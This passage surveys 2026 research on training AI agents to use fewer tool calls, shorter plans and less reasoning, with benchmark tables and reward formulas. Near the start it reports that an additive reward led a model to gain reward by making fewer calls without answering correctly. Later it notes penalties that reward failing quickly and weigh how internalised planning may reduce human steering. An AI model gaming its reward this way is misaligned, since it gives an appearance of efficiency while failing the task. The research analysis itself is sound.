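| None | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| One | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Because the two parts are multiplied, a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls it used. Gate works similarly for whole tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the parts, but the model learned to raise its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. As the table shows, a wrong answer then earns 1 with no calls and 0.5 with four, so a model that is likely to fail earns more by making no calls.

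They compared OTC with Search-R1, which trains a model to search and rewards it only for correctness. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy and searches per question. Natural Questions contains real search engine queries.

| Model and algorithm | Reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PPO | Correctness | 44.9%, 3.28 | 38.0%, 3.74 |
| 7 billion, PPO | OTC | 44.6%, 1.04 | 38.3%, 1.46 |
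| 7 billion, GRPO | Correctness | 39.9%, 1.70 | 34.1%, 2.11 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | OTC | 44.4%, 0.99 | 36.6%, 1.01 |
| 3 billion, PPO | Correctness | 40.3%, 1.74 | 27.9%, 1.72 |
| 3 billion, PPO | OTC | 35.5%, 1.01 | 26.0%, 1.03 |

The larger PPO model made 68% fewer searches on Natural Questions with almost no change in accuracy, while the smaller one's accuracy fell by nearly five points. Some of the savings come from the prompt rather than the reward, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary.

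An average so close to one search could mean that a model had learned to search once on every question. This seems unlikely for the larger PPO model, since it averaged 1.9 searches on 2Wiki, another set of questions that draw on several articles. The larger GRPO model averaged 0.94 searches there, and its accuracy was 31.1%, compared with 34.0% for the model trained on correctness alone.

Wang and colleagues summarise their results with "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. On 2Wiki, it rose from 0.13 to 0.33 for the GRPO model, which looks like a great improvement even though accuracy fell by three points. The ratio favours agents that rarely call their tools, so it should be reported with accuracy.

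The reward has the same bias in a milder form. Suppose a model answers a kind of question correctly 60% of the time with one search and 55% of the time from memory. If some rollout has ever answered without searching, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52 with the search and 0.55 from memory, so the reward favors the less accurate policy. A reward like Gate doesn't force this trade-off, because it applies no penalty within the budget, but it also gives the agent no reason to use less than the budget allows.

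A single lucky guess can set n, the estimate of the fewest calls needed, to zero, and the version of OTC that Wang and colleagues used with GRPO keeps the lowest value found at any point in training. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains web agents, also compares each rollout with the most efficient one found, but only within the current batch, so a lucky guess doesn't affect later comparisons. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) scores success and efficiency separately instead of combining them, although it too treats the most efficient success as the ideal.

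Where a reference solution exists, the number of calls it makes is a safer standard. *Synthesize and Reward* penalises only the calls beyond that number plus some slack. It counts calls rather than steps, so an agent that correctly makes three calls at once is penalised no more than one that makes them in turn.

### Protecting the tools on hard tasks

Penalizing every tool call equally may do the most harm on tasks where tools matter most. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may stop a model from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them before learning when they help.

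*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) penalizes Python calls only in correct rollouts, and only on tasks that the model solves in more than 20% of its attempts. On GSM8K, this reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 0.83 to 0.02 per question, with accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy was 37.1% instead of 33.8%. On AMC 2023, another competition, accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Primary-school arithmetic rarely needs a Python program, so the large reduction on GSM8K mainly reflects unnecessary calls by the ordinary agent.

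They also limit the penalty so that it can't turn a correct rollout's advantage negative when other rollouts have failed. If every rollout is correct, the formula still gives a small negative advantage to those with more calls than average, because otherwise training could not favor successes with fewer calls. The limit prevents the huge advantage that GRPO can produce from a trivial difference in the number of calls.

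The comparison between AdaTIR and OTC doesn't settle which reward is better, because AdaTIR was limited to one call per question, while the published OTC results allowed up to three. On AIME 2024, the one-call agent scored 33.3%, compared with 26.7% for its own baseline, a difference of two problems.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, combine a stated budget with a charge for searches. Their agent, AnySearch, first trains with a reminder of its remaining searches at every turn. Later it sees only the total at the start and has to keep count itself. A correct answer earns a bonus, which is the unused share of the budget multiplied by a comparison with the other correct rollouts:

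bonus = (unused searches ÷ budget) × (1 − (searches − fewest) ÷ (most − fewest))

With a budget of five searches, correct answers after one, two and four searches earn bonuses of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Training multiplies these bonuses by the share of the group that was correct, so searching less earns little extra reward on questions that the agent usually gets wrong.

That multiplier seems to help. On 2Wiki, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with it, 35.4% with the bonus fixed at full strength, and 34.8% with no bonus. The model made about 1.1 searches per question with either version of the bonus (accuracy divided by tool productivity) and about 1.5 with no bonus. These differences are small and come from one model and one set of questions.

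AnySearch trained on budgets of one to five searches and continued to improve at budgets of six to eight. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts, its accuracy rose from about 40% at five searches to about 42% at eight, while Search-R1 levelled off at around 37%. However, this was an easy test of rationing. On HotpotQA with a budget of six, the same accuracy-to-productivity calculation gives AnySearch only 1.1 searches per question, so the limit can rarely have restricted its searches. The tightest budgets in AppWorld, which most rollouts of an ordinary agent would have exceeded, are a much harder test of whether an agent can plan within a budget.

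## Training an agent to decide when to plan

An agent that keeps to its budget may still reason before every action, as ReAct prompts it to do, even though many actions don't need reasoning. Once the desk-lamp agent has decided to carry the paper to the desk, it gains little from reconsidering that decision on the way. It could save tokens by planning only at the steps that need a plan, provided it can tell which ones do.

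Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a small model to decide when to plan. At each step, the model may write a plan first and then outputs an action. The latest plan stays in the model's context, so the model continues with it until it writes a new one.

### What a new plan is worth

The benefit of planning, which Paglieri and colleagues call the planning advantage, is

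planning advantage = expected future reward with a new plan − expected future reward with the current plan

The first term is an average over the plans the model might write. Suppose the desk-lamp agent finds no paper on the coffee table. Its old plan now has a 50% chance of success, and a new one would raise that to 80%. With a reward of 1 for success, the planning advantage is 0.3. If the paper had been there, a new plan would probably have repeated the old one, and the advantage would have been about zero.

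Against this benefit stand three costs: tokens, delay and instability. The token cost is proportional to the plan's length. Delay matters to a robot, but not in the turn-based games of these experiments, which wait for the agent to move. Instability arises because an agent that keeps changing its plan may leave each one half done. Paglieri and colleagues model it as

instability cost = k × f × (1 − Q)

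where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. With a quality of 0.7, planning at every step costs 0.3k and planning at every fourth step costs 0.075k. Perfect plans would cost nothing, however often the agent made them.

The agent never calculates these quantities. The training objective is to maximise the expected total, over all steps, of

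task reward − (price per token × length of any new plan)

Delay and instability have no separate terms because they should lower the task reward anyway. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a 60-token plan incurs a penalty of 0.06, well below the advantage of 0.3 in the example. At 0.005 per token, the penalty is 0.3, so planning gives no net benefit.

### Planning at fixed intervals

Before training anything, Paglieri and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to plan every k steps in two environments. Crafter is a survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as crafting tools. The other is a graph search in which the agent moves from node to node towards a target and sees only nearby connections. The Crafter results follow, with reward as a share of the maximum.

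| When the 70B model planned | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps did best, but compared with never planning, it raised the reward by only a tenth and used 21 times as many tokens. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the gain in reward.

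Performance in the graph search also peaked at an intermediate planning frequency. The agent that planned constantly backtracked the most, meaning it returned to the node it had occupied two moves earlier. This fits the idea that constant replanning makes behavior unstable, although agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. Occasional planning seems to make an agent more stable, and constant replanning seems to undo that effect.

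The pattern did not hold for every model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search with no plan or with about one at the start. In Crafter, it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it uses for thinking. The best planning frequency evidently depends on the model and the task, so it makes sense to let the agent learn it. Instructions alone did not work, because untrained models prompted to plan only when necessary often either always planned or never did.

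### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

Training had two stages. The 70B model first played 1,024 games of Crafter as a teacher. In each game it planned at a fixed interval, drawn at random from 2 to 12 steps, and 16 prompts elicited different kinds of plan, such as naming the next subgoal or comparing approaches. Llama-3.1-8B then learned to imitate these games, including skipping the plan on most steps. A second copy of the 8B model learned from the same games with the plans deleted.

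In the second stage, Paglieri and colleagues trained both copies on Crafter with PPO. They also applied PPO directly to the original 8B model to see whether the imitation stage was necessary. The table gives reward and output tokens.

| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286, 992 | 0.343, 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274, 505 | 0.210, 10,819 |
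| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298, 878 | 0.387, 1,714 |

After both stages, the planning agent scored slightly higher than the best untrained 70B agent (0.387 against 0.379) and used 85% fewer tokens. The difference in reward is small enough to be chance, and the 70B model had no practice at the game. The bottom row gives a more informative comparison, in which the agent that could plan earned 0.089 (30%) more reward and used about twice as many tokens.

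Nearly all of the token saving came from imitation. After imitation, the planning agent used 84% fewer tokens than the 70B model. Reinforcement learning then cut its tokens by only another 8% and mainly raised its reward.

Reinforcement learning also improved how the agent handled its plans, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The share of plans completed within 15 steps rose from 16% to 20%. The share of new plans with a good justification rose from 35% to 41%, though most still lacked one. Finishing the previous plan counted as a good justification, as did an unexpected event such as a monster appearing, so the two measures overlap.

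Without the imitation stage, the agent that could choose when to plan scored lower than the one that never planned, and it wrote over 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces, and the original model apparently produced few useful plans.

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Slow*, found a similar need for varied examples. At each step their agent, CogRouter, picks one of four depths of thought, which range from responding immediately to comparing the consequences of several actions. It first learned from examples with randomly chosen depths. Without that stage, its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, and it almost never responded immediately. When GPT-4o chose the depths in the examples, the success rate was 87.5%, and the trained agent used the same depth at 92% of its steps.

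Balanced examples weren't sufficient either. From the same starting point, plain GRPO led the agent to think at the greatest depth in 77% of ALFWorld steps. CogRouter's training instead generates reasoning at all four depths for each step of a successful rollout, and gives more of the advantage to the depths that make the successful action more probable. The resulting agent succeeded in an average of 82.3% of tasks across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, compared with 68.3% for GRPO, and used 62% fewer tokens.

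### Where the planning goes when plans cost more

Although the training objective includes a penalty on plan tokens, Paglieri and colleagues dropped explicit penalties from their main approach. In early runs that penalised frequent planning, long outputs and invalid actions, agents often stopped planning entirely. Without these penalties, the agent still learned to plan less often and more briefly.

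In a separate experiment, Paglieri and colleagues penalised agents by 0.001 or 0.005 per plan token. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that well-trained agents internalise planning, so that the model's weights take over the role of the written plans.

The alternative is that a practised agent needs less planning. Planning must help in Crafter at some stage of training, because the agent that never planned did much worse. But an agent that has learned with plans may keep good habits after it stops writing plans, such as making a tool as soon as it has the materials. These habits require no thought about the future, but they fail when the situation changes, whereas a hidden plan could adapt.

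Research on unwritten planning gives limited support to the stronger reading. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, searched Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for internal representations of a later word that influence the words before it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" over "a". This planning ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained a tiny model to find paths in graphs while gradually deleting the written steps. The model learned to do the steps internally on simple graphs, but its performance collapsed on deeper or more branching ones. Training can therefore move some planning into a model's hidden computation, but planning a long sequence of Crafter goals this way would be much harder.

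A third possibility is that the few remaining plans last longer. An agent that writes one plan and follows it for twenty steps has neither internalised planning nor stopped needing it. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful rollouts, deleted all reasoning after a chosen step, and had the model generate the next actions again. The model could often reproduce the original actions, sometimes for only one step and sometimes for several. The earlier actions and observations stayed in the text, so the earlier reasoning may not be the only cause.

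The Crafter experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Deleting the remaining plans from a penalised agent's text would show whether it still relied on them. Changing the game's crafting rules would then help distinguish hidden planning from habit. Until someone runs such tests, habits and longer-lasting plans seem the safer explanation, because neither requires an 8B model to plan far ahead in its hidden computation. If so, an agent penalised for planning may do well on familiar tasks but poorly on the first task that needs a new plan.

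### Steering an agent with written plans

Explicit plans let people read what an agent intends, and Paglieri and colleagues see another reason to keep them. They argue that people can steer an agent effectively only if it has learned to follow written plans. In a demonstration, a person replaced the agent's plans with instructions such as going east to look for iron. After about 20 attempts, the agent collected a diamond, which completes the game. None of the agents playing alone did so in 100 runs.

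The agent that had been through both training stages followed human plans more reliably than the original model or the one trained only by imitation. Practice at carrying out its own plans seems to have helped it carry out other people's. The comparison didn't include an agent that had stopped planning because of a penalty, so the claim that people lose control of an agent when it internalises planning is plausible but untested. Such an agent might still follow a plan that someone put in its prompt, since writing plans and following them are different skills.

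### When reasoning isn't lookahead

An agent that writes out a plan may still do little planning in the strict sense. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning picks the action that looks best now, while planning compares what each action would lead to. By their definition, a planner must simulate what follows each action, use the outcomes to revise its estimate of how good the first action is, and commit to only one action before planning again.

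Their central proof uses an example in which an agent scores action A at 0.6 and action B at 0.4, but A leads to a dead end and B to a reward of 100. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action gets nothing, and this shortfall can be made arbitrarily large. Keeping the best few options, called beam search, doesn't solve the problem, because adding enough higher-scoring dead ends pushes B off the list. An agent that simulates far enough ahead to see the reward chooses B.

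The proof shows that such traps can exist, not that they are common, and it depends on the scores being local. If the agent's reasoning already accounted for the dead end, B would score higher and the same rule would choose correctly. A Crafter plan to find iron, place a furnace and then make a pickaxe clearly extends beyond the next action, but it usually doesn't include a comparison with other plans or a check of whether the steps would work. In one of Paglieri and colleagues' examples, the agent collected the iron and then failed because it had no furnace within reach.

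Wang and colleagues tested agents on questions that are answered by following links through a database of facts. They compared an agent that scores one step at a time with their own method, FLARE, which simulates several sequences of up to three actions, has a language model compare them, takes one action and then starts again. When they built attractive wrong turns into the first decision, the one-step agent took them 55.6% of the time and FLARE 17.8%. After a first mistake, the one-step agent recovered in 5.4% of cases and FLARE in 29.7%.

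Such search uses many tokens. The full method used about 21,000 per question, and 34,000 without a memory that reuses earlier evaluations. In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for plain ReAct and 77.4% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning that reasons before acting. Wang and colleagues regard such training as planning done in advance and stored in the weights, which leaves the agent unable to revise its early choices properly, but this made almost no difference to success, at least in ALFWorld.

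FLARE replans at every step, a practice that hurt the agents in Crafter. The formula for instability could reconcile these results, because the harm from frequent planning disappears as the plans get better. FLARE tests its options by simulation, so a new plan is more likely to be an improvement. The Crafter agents wrote each new plan without testing it, so a later plan could easily be worse than the one it replaced.

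### Learning which reasoning to skip

Several methods from 2026 train an agent to choose how much to reason at each step, whether or not that reasoning is planning. Among those that train the agent itself, Cheng and colleagues' RACE is one of the most broadly tested, on four benchmarks and with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

RACE starts from complete rollouts with reasoning at every step and tests which passages it can delete. Beginning at the second step, it removes one passage at a time and recalculates the average log-probability of the original action at that step and at every later step. If none falls by more than a threshold, RACE keeps the deletion. Otherwise, it restores the passage. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Deleting the reasoning at step 2 lowers the log-probability of that step's action from −0.20 to −0.25 and the next action's from −0.10 to −0.12, so RACE keeps the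 deletion. Deleting the reasoning at step 3 then lowers the log-probability of that step's action from −0.12 to −0.90, so RACE restores the passage.

This takes little compute because the model scores existing actions instead of generating new ones. One weakness is that each deletion is judged against the already shortened record, so a late action can lose a little support many times without any single loss crossing the threshold.

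The model first imitates the shortened rollouts. During reinforcement learning, RACE repeats the deletion test on each new successful rollout. It stops GRPO from reinforcing the unnecessary passages and separately trains the model to end its reasoning immediately at those steps. Failed rollouts get the ordinary update. There is no length penalty, so the agent can't gain anything by reasoning less when it fails.

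The table compares RACE with imitation and GRPO without the deletion test, for the 9-billion-parameter model. DeepSearch consists of questions that require searches.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training: success, reasoning tokens | RACE: success, reasoning tokens | Steps without reasoning under RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6%, 2,073 | 73.3%, 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0%, 2,702 | 53.4%, 535 | 56% |
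| AppWorld | 65.3%, 3,545 | 65.1%, 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8%, 2,163 | 35.0%, 822 | 6% |

RACE cut reasoning by 32% to 80% and changed success by at most 1.4 points. On DeepSearch, the agent rarely skipped reasoning, so the reduction came mainly from shorter passages. On ScienceWorld, it skipped reasoning at most steps but wrote about twice as much as before at the others, 273 tokens instead of 132.

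The imitation stage alone did not keep reasoning short. When ordinary GRPO followed it, reasoning on AppWorld grew from 3,330 tokens to 8,574. GRPO had similarly pushed CogRouter's agent towards its deepest level. The reasoning of Paglieri and colleagues' agent didn't grow in this way, perhaps because they had capped every output at 200 tokens.

RACE may also keep more reasoning than some tasks need. A variant that let GRPO reinforce the unnecessary passages, but still trained the model to end them, scored 73.0% on ScienceWorld with only 609 tokens. On WebShop, however, the variant cut reasoning to 124 tokens and lost 7 points, so reasoning this briefly can reduce task success. On AppWorld it lost 8 points while using more reasoning than RACE, 3,161 tokens instead of 1,900.

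### Measuring what extra thought is worth

RACE tests whether the agent would take the same action without reasoning. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to the planning advantage. It saves the state of a task partway through and finishes the task twice from there, once with a short reasoning allowance for the next step and once with a long one, typically 128 and 1,024 tokens. Both runs follow the same policy after that step. The difference in their final results estimates the value of the longer reasoning, including any later mistakes it prevented.

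If a run with short reasoning fails after 6,000 tokens and one with longer reasoning succeeds after 4,000, longer reasoning raises the quality score by 1 and uses a third fewer tokens. A small controller learns to predict both differences from the task history, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the remaining budget shrinks. The agent's own model doesn't change. In use, the controller picks one limit on reasoning at each step, and the agent runs the task only once.

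On one memory test, this agent answered 81.3% of 155 questions correctly, compared with 74.8% when it always had the long allowance and 71.0% when it always had the short one. On another, it scored 81.3%, below the 83.9% it scored with the long allowance. It solved 93 of 126 programming problems, compared with 92 with the long allowance, and used half as many tokens.

The reported leads over other methods are much larger, up to 32.9 points, but the choice of allowance accounts for little of them. In the case with the largest lead, the best rival scored 44.5%, the agent scored 74.2% with the short allowance throughout, and the controller raised that to 77.4%. The memory controllers also learned from at most two dozen pairs of runs, one run per allowance. Halving the learned penalty for budget use lowered the score on the first memory test from 81.3% to 72.9%, and doubling it lowered the score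 to 76.1%. With so little data, the general idea is more convincing than the particular controller.

In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to choose low, medium or high effort for an agent at each step, first by imitation and then with GRPO. A successful rollout earns 5 points minus the average penalty for its steps, while a failed one has no such penalty, so failing quickly brings no benefit. Because the penalty is an average, adding needless low-effort steps would lower it. For example, four high-effort steps have an average penalty of 1.0, and adding four low-effort ones reduces it to 0.6. In the tests, however, the number of steps barely changed.

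In simulated customer service for a shop, ARES achieved a success rate of 58.5%, compared with 54.8% for constant high effort, and used 53% fewer reasoning tokens. On the airline version, ARES reached 42.0% with 133,000 tokens in total, while constant high effort reached 38.0% with 873,000. But constant medium effort also reached 42.0%, using 98,000 tokens and no training.

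## Scheduling the training so that hard tasks still get long reasoning

A length penalty that suits routine tasks can leave a model unable to reason for longer on hard ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls this problem length overfitting. The paper reports that models trained under rigid token budgets often failed to benefit from larger ones. They kept using the shortened reasoning they had learned, even on complex problems with plenty of tokens available.

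A developer who tests a model only at its training budget will miss length overfitting. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems with 4,000 tokens and 75% with 30,000. After training on a 4,000-token budget, it still solves 50% with 4,000 tokens but only 52% with 30,000. The controller that Xia and colleagues trained with a penalty only for overruns behaved similarly, stopping at about 5,500 tokens even when its budget was more than twice that.

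Several groups have tried to prevent the problem by changing when the penalty applies and to which problems, while keeping its formula fairly simple.

### Alternating limited and free phases

Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, gives each problem its own length budget. At the start of training, the model attempts each problem several times, and Toggle sets the budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the correct answers. The budget then stays fixed.

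Training alternates between a limited phase and a free phase, switching after a set number of updates. In the limited phase, the length budget applies only to problems where the share of correct attempts has reached a threshold, λ. A correct answer to one of these problems scores 0 if it exceeds the budget. In the free phase, only correctness counts, and the model can write up to its maximum length.

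For example, suppose the first attempts at a problem include five correct answers, with 3,000, 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 tokens. The budget at the 50th percentile is then 6,000 tokens, and suppose λ is 0.5. Later in training, the model gets the problem right in three of four attempts. Moonshot's training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives these results.

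| Attempt | Reward, limited phase | Advantage, limited phase | Reward, free phase | Advantage, free phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 5,500 tokens | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

In the limited phase, training discourages the 8,000-token answer as strongly as the wrong one. In the free phase, it encourages that answer as much as the shorter correct ones. If the 8,000-token answer had been the only correct one, the 25% success rate would have been below the threshold, so its advantage would have been +0.75 in both phases.

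The free phase does little to undo the shortening on easy problems. Once the model solves a problem at every attempt, all the advantages in the free phase are zero, so the reward doesn't push the answers to get longer again. The limited phase can still favour the attempts within budget. The free phase therefore mainly affects problems that the model sometimes fails, where longer reasoning may help.

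Toggle also fixes the budget at the start. If Toggle kept recalculating it from the latest correct answers, each round of shortening would lower the budget for the next.

The threshold is less protective of problems of medium difficulty. A model may solve a problem 60% of the time, but only by reasoning at length, and the limited phase then discourages the answers that work. If this pushes the success rate below λ, the budget stops applying, so the threshold limits the damage but does not prevent it. The free phase gives the model a chance to recover.

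Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, an earlier model. Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance, and the model made far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. After training on only mathematics and programming, the model also wrote less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, but its accuracy fell slightly. Both benchmarks consist of single questions, so these results are only weak evidence of how Toggle would affect long agent tasks.

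These results compare K2 Thinking before and after Toggle, but don't compare Toggle with a constant budget. They are therefore good evidence that Toggle saves tokens with little loss of performance, but weaker evidence that the alternation prevents length overfitting. K2.5, which also trained with a reward for keeping to budgets, beat K2 Thinking on all seven reasoning benchmarks that Moonshot compared and used fewer tokens on six. On one mathematics competition, K2.5 reached 95.4% accuracy with 27,000 tokens, while K2 Thinking reached 89.4% with 35,000. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

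### Waiting until the model is right

A length penalty at the start of training may discourage long attempts before the model has learned which ones succeed. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, therefore use a "lazy" penalty, which applies only once accuracy in training is improving steadily. Even then, it affects only correct answers that exceed the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance. If the shortest has 2,000 tokens and the tolerance is 500, an answer of 2,400 tokens is not penalized.

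On logic problems, this cut the average length of responses during training by 40%, and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, responses were 33% shorter with about the same performance. Shorter responses also reduce the computation needed for training, much of which goes to generating rollouts.

The lazy penalty also applies to hard problems, though. If a 500-token guess at a hard problem is correct, its length becomes the standard, and a careful 5,000-token solution loses reward. OTC, which rewards fewer tool calls, has the same weakness.

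*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a schedule closer to Toggle. Each problem's budget is the median length of correct answers from earlier versions of the model, and it stays fixed. Training again alternates between constrained and free phases, but the penalty in the constrained phase is gradual:

reward = correctness − α × p × (length − budget) ÷ (maximum length − budget)

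Here p is the share of attempts that are fully correct. The fraction stays between 0 and 1, so an answer within budget is not penalized. With α below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

For the four attempts in the table, with a maximum length of 16,000 tokens and α at 0.5, the correct 8,000-token answer loses 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075 and scores 0.925. After subtracting the group's mean, its advantage is +0.23, compared with −0.5 in Toggle's limited phase. Training still encourages the long success, only a little less than the short ones. If it were the only success, p would be 0.25 and it would lose only 0.025.

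The multiplier p also removes one incentive to give up. When every attempt fails, p is zero, so a short failed attempt scores no better than a long one.

It is hard to tell how well this schedule works because Boss Zhipin's researchers report results only for their whole reinforcement learning pipeline. The pipeline raised accuracy and shortened output on all six benchmarks they show, but much of the shortening may have come from an earlier stage, before the length penalty was applied. In that stage, a reward model scored the overall quality of responses and penalized repetition and pointless continuation. During this stage, the average length on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 25,905 tokens to 15,182, while accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.1%. On PinchBench, a set of agent tasks, the length fell from 20,515 tokens to 11,808 and accuracy rose from 55.9% to 75.5%.

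The length penalty was part of the model's reasoning training. The model was then trained as an agent in a separate stage, mostly on fairly easy tasks with short rollouts, because these gave a model of this size more stable training and larger gains. The results therefore don't show how a length schedule would affect an agent trained on long, difficult tasks.

### Crude penalties and better optimisation

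Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that models lose accuracy mainly because the usual training methods handle length penalties badly, rather than because of the penalties themselves. To test this, they cut each answer off at 4,000 tokens and scored it 0 if it was unfinished, which is about the simplest length penalty available. They then fixed three faults in the training.

The first fault is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group, which gives rare successes extra weight. With a tight limit, a success may be rare only because most attempts reached the limit before finishing. A single success in 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each success when eight of the 16 succeed. Liu and colleagues instead subtract each group's mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so the single success counts less than twice as much as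 each of the eight. In their tests on AIME 2024, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with the new divisor it began to recover after about 100 updates and ended around 3 points higher at a similar length.

The second concerns clipping, which limits the size of each update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before training stops pushing it up, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. Unlikely tokens therefore have little room to become common. Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to change direction. Without them, the model settles too early on a narrow range of answers, a problem known as entropy collapse. Raising the upper limit kept the model using these words.

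The third is a shortage of useful comparisons. Early in training, all 16 attempts scored 0 on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they exceeded the limit. Later, all 16 scored 1 on about 40% of the problems. Liu and colleagues discard problems on which every attempt gets the same score and draw new ones until the batch is full, as DAPO does.

This filter also works as a schedule, because harder problems enter the training as the model becomes able to solve them within the limit. Without the filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens despite a 4,000-token limit, a small case of length overfitting. With it, answers shrank quickly and then grew again to use the available space.

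Liu and colleagues tested the full recipe on two of DeepSeek's distilled models and on Nemotron, a stronger 8-billion-parameter model. They raised the limit to 6,000 tokens for Nemotron. The last column gives the average length over five mathematics sets.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, original | 84.3% | 29.8% | 10,499 |
| 1.5 billion, DLER | 87.0% | 34.4% | 2,466 |
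| 7 billion, original | 93.6% | 55.4% | 7,747 |
| 7 billion, DLER | 94.2% | 55.6% | 2,405 |
| Nemotron, original | 95.4% | 66.4% | 5,996 |
| Nemotron, DLER | 95.0% | 63.5% | 2,735 |
| Nemotron, merged | 95.2% | 66.7% | 3,237 |

DLER shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 77% and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 69%, and both models became more accurate. These are among the best trade-offs reported for models of this kind. However, the gains are measured against the original models, and Arora and Zanette found that reinforcement learning can make such distilled models' answers shorter or more accurate even without a length penalty. DLER's penalty may therefore have reduced accuracy somewhat, with the rest of the training making up for the loss.

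Nemotron lost almost three points on AIME 2024 despite the better optimisation. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a strong model. They recovered it by merging the trained model with the original. They took the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. The merged model was as accurate as the original, and its outputs were still 46% shorter.

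They also argue that shorter answers make better use of a large budget, because a model can write many of them at once. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model took 85 seconds to produce 256 attempts at an AIME problem, and at least one attempt was correct on 83.3% of the problems. The original model reached the same figure with 16 attempts but took 221 seconds. At their average lengths, though, the 256 short attempts total about 827,000 tokens and the 16 long ones about 212,000, so DLER was faster but used almost four times as many tokens. For the smaller models, DLER used less time and fewer tokens. In either case, someone has to identify the correct attempt.

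Liu and colleagues tested whether the penalty's formula matters by running their recipe with several others, including L1-Max. All of them fell along roughly the same curve of accuracy against length. Changing the penalty moved the model along that curve, but no formula gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the rest. Training by cutting answers off took the least compute.

This seems to conflict with what Lamb and colleagues found. Their agents did worse when training cut rollouts off at the budget than when it let them overrun and scored them 0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't explain the difference, because Lamb and colleagues didn't use it. The other two fixes might narrow the gap, but nobody has tried the full DLER recipe on a budgeted agent.

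The two experiments also made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested cutting answers off against penalties that used other formulas, on mathematics problems. Lamb and colleagues compared two rewards that differed only in whether the steps over budget entered the training data. For an agent, those steps may contain something new, such as a tool result or a message that the budget has run out. The later part of a long mathematical answer contains only the model's own text, so cutting it off may lose less.

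DLER makes a strong case for checking the optimiser before inventing a new penalty formula when accuracy falls under a length penalty. Its broader claim, that the choice of penalty only moves a model along a fixed curve, doesn't yet extend to agents. Lamb and colleagues kept the training the same and found average gaps of up to 11 points between rewards, though mostly from single runs.

### One model with several effort settings

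A developer who offers low and high effort settings needs short reasoning at one and long reasoning at the other, so length overfitting would defeat the purpose. Moonshot deals with this in its larger model, Kimi K3, by training the effort levels separately. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several effort levels. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that this produced nine expert models, one for each kind of task at low, high and max effort.

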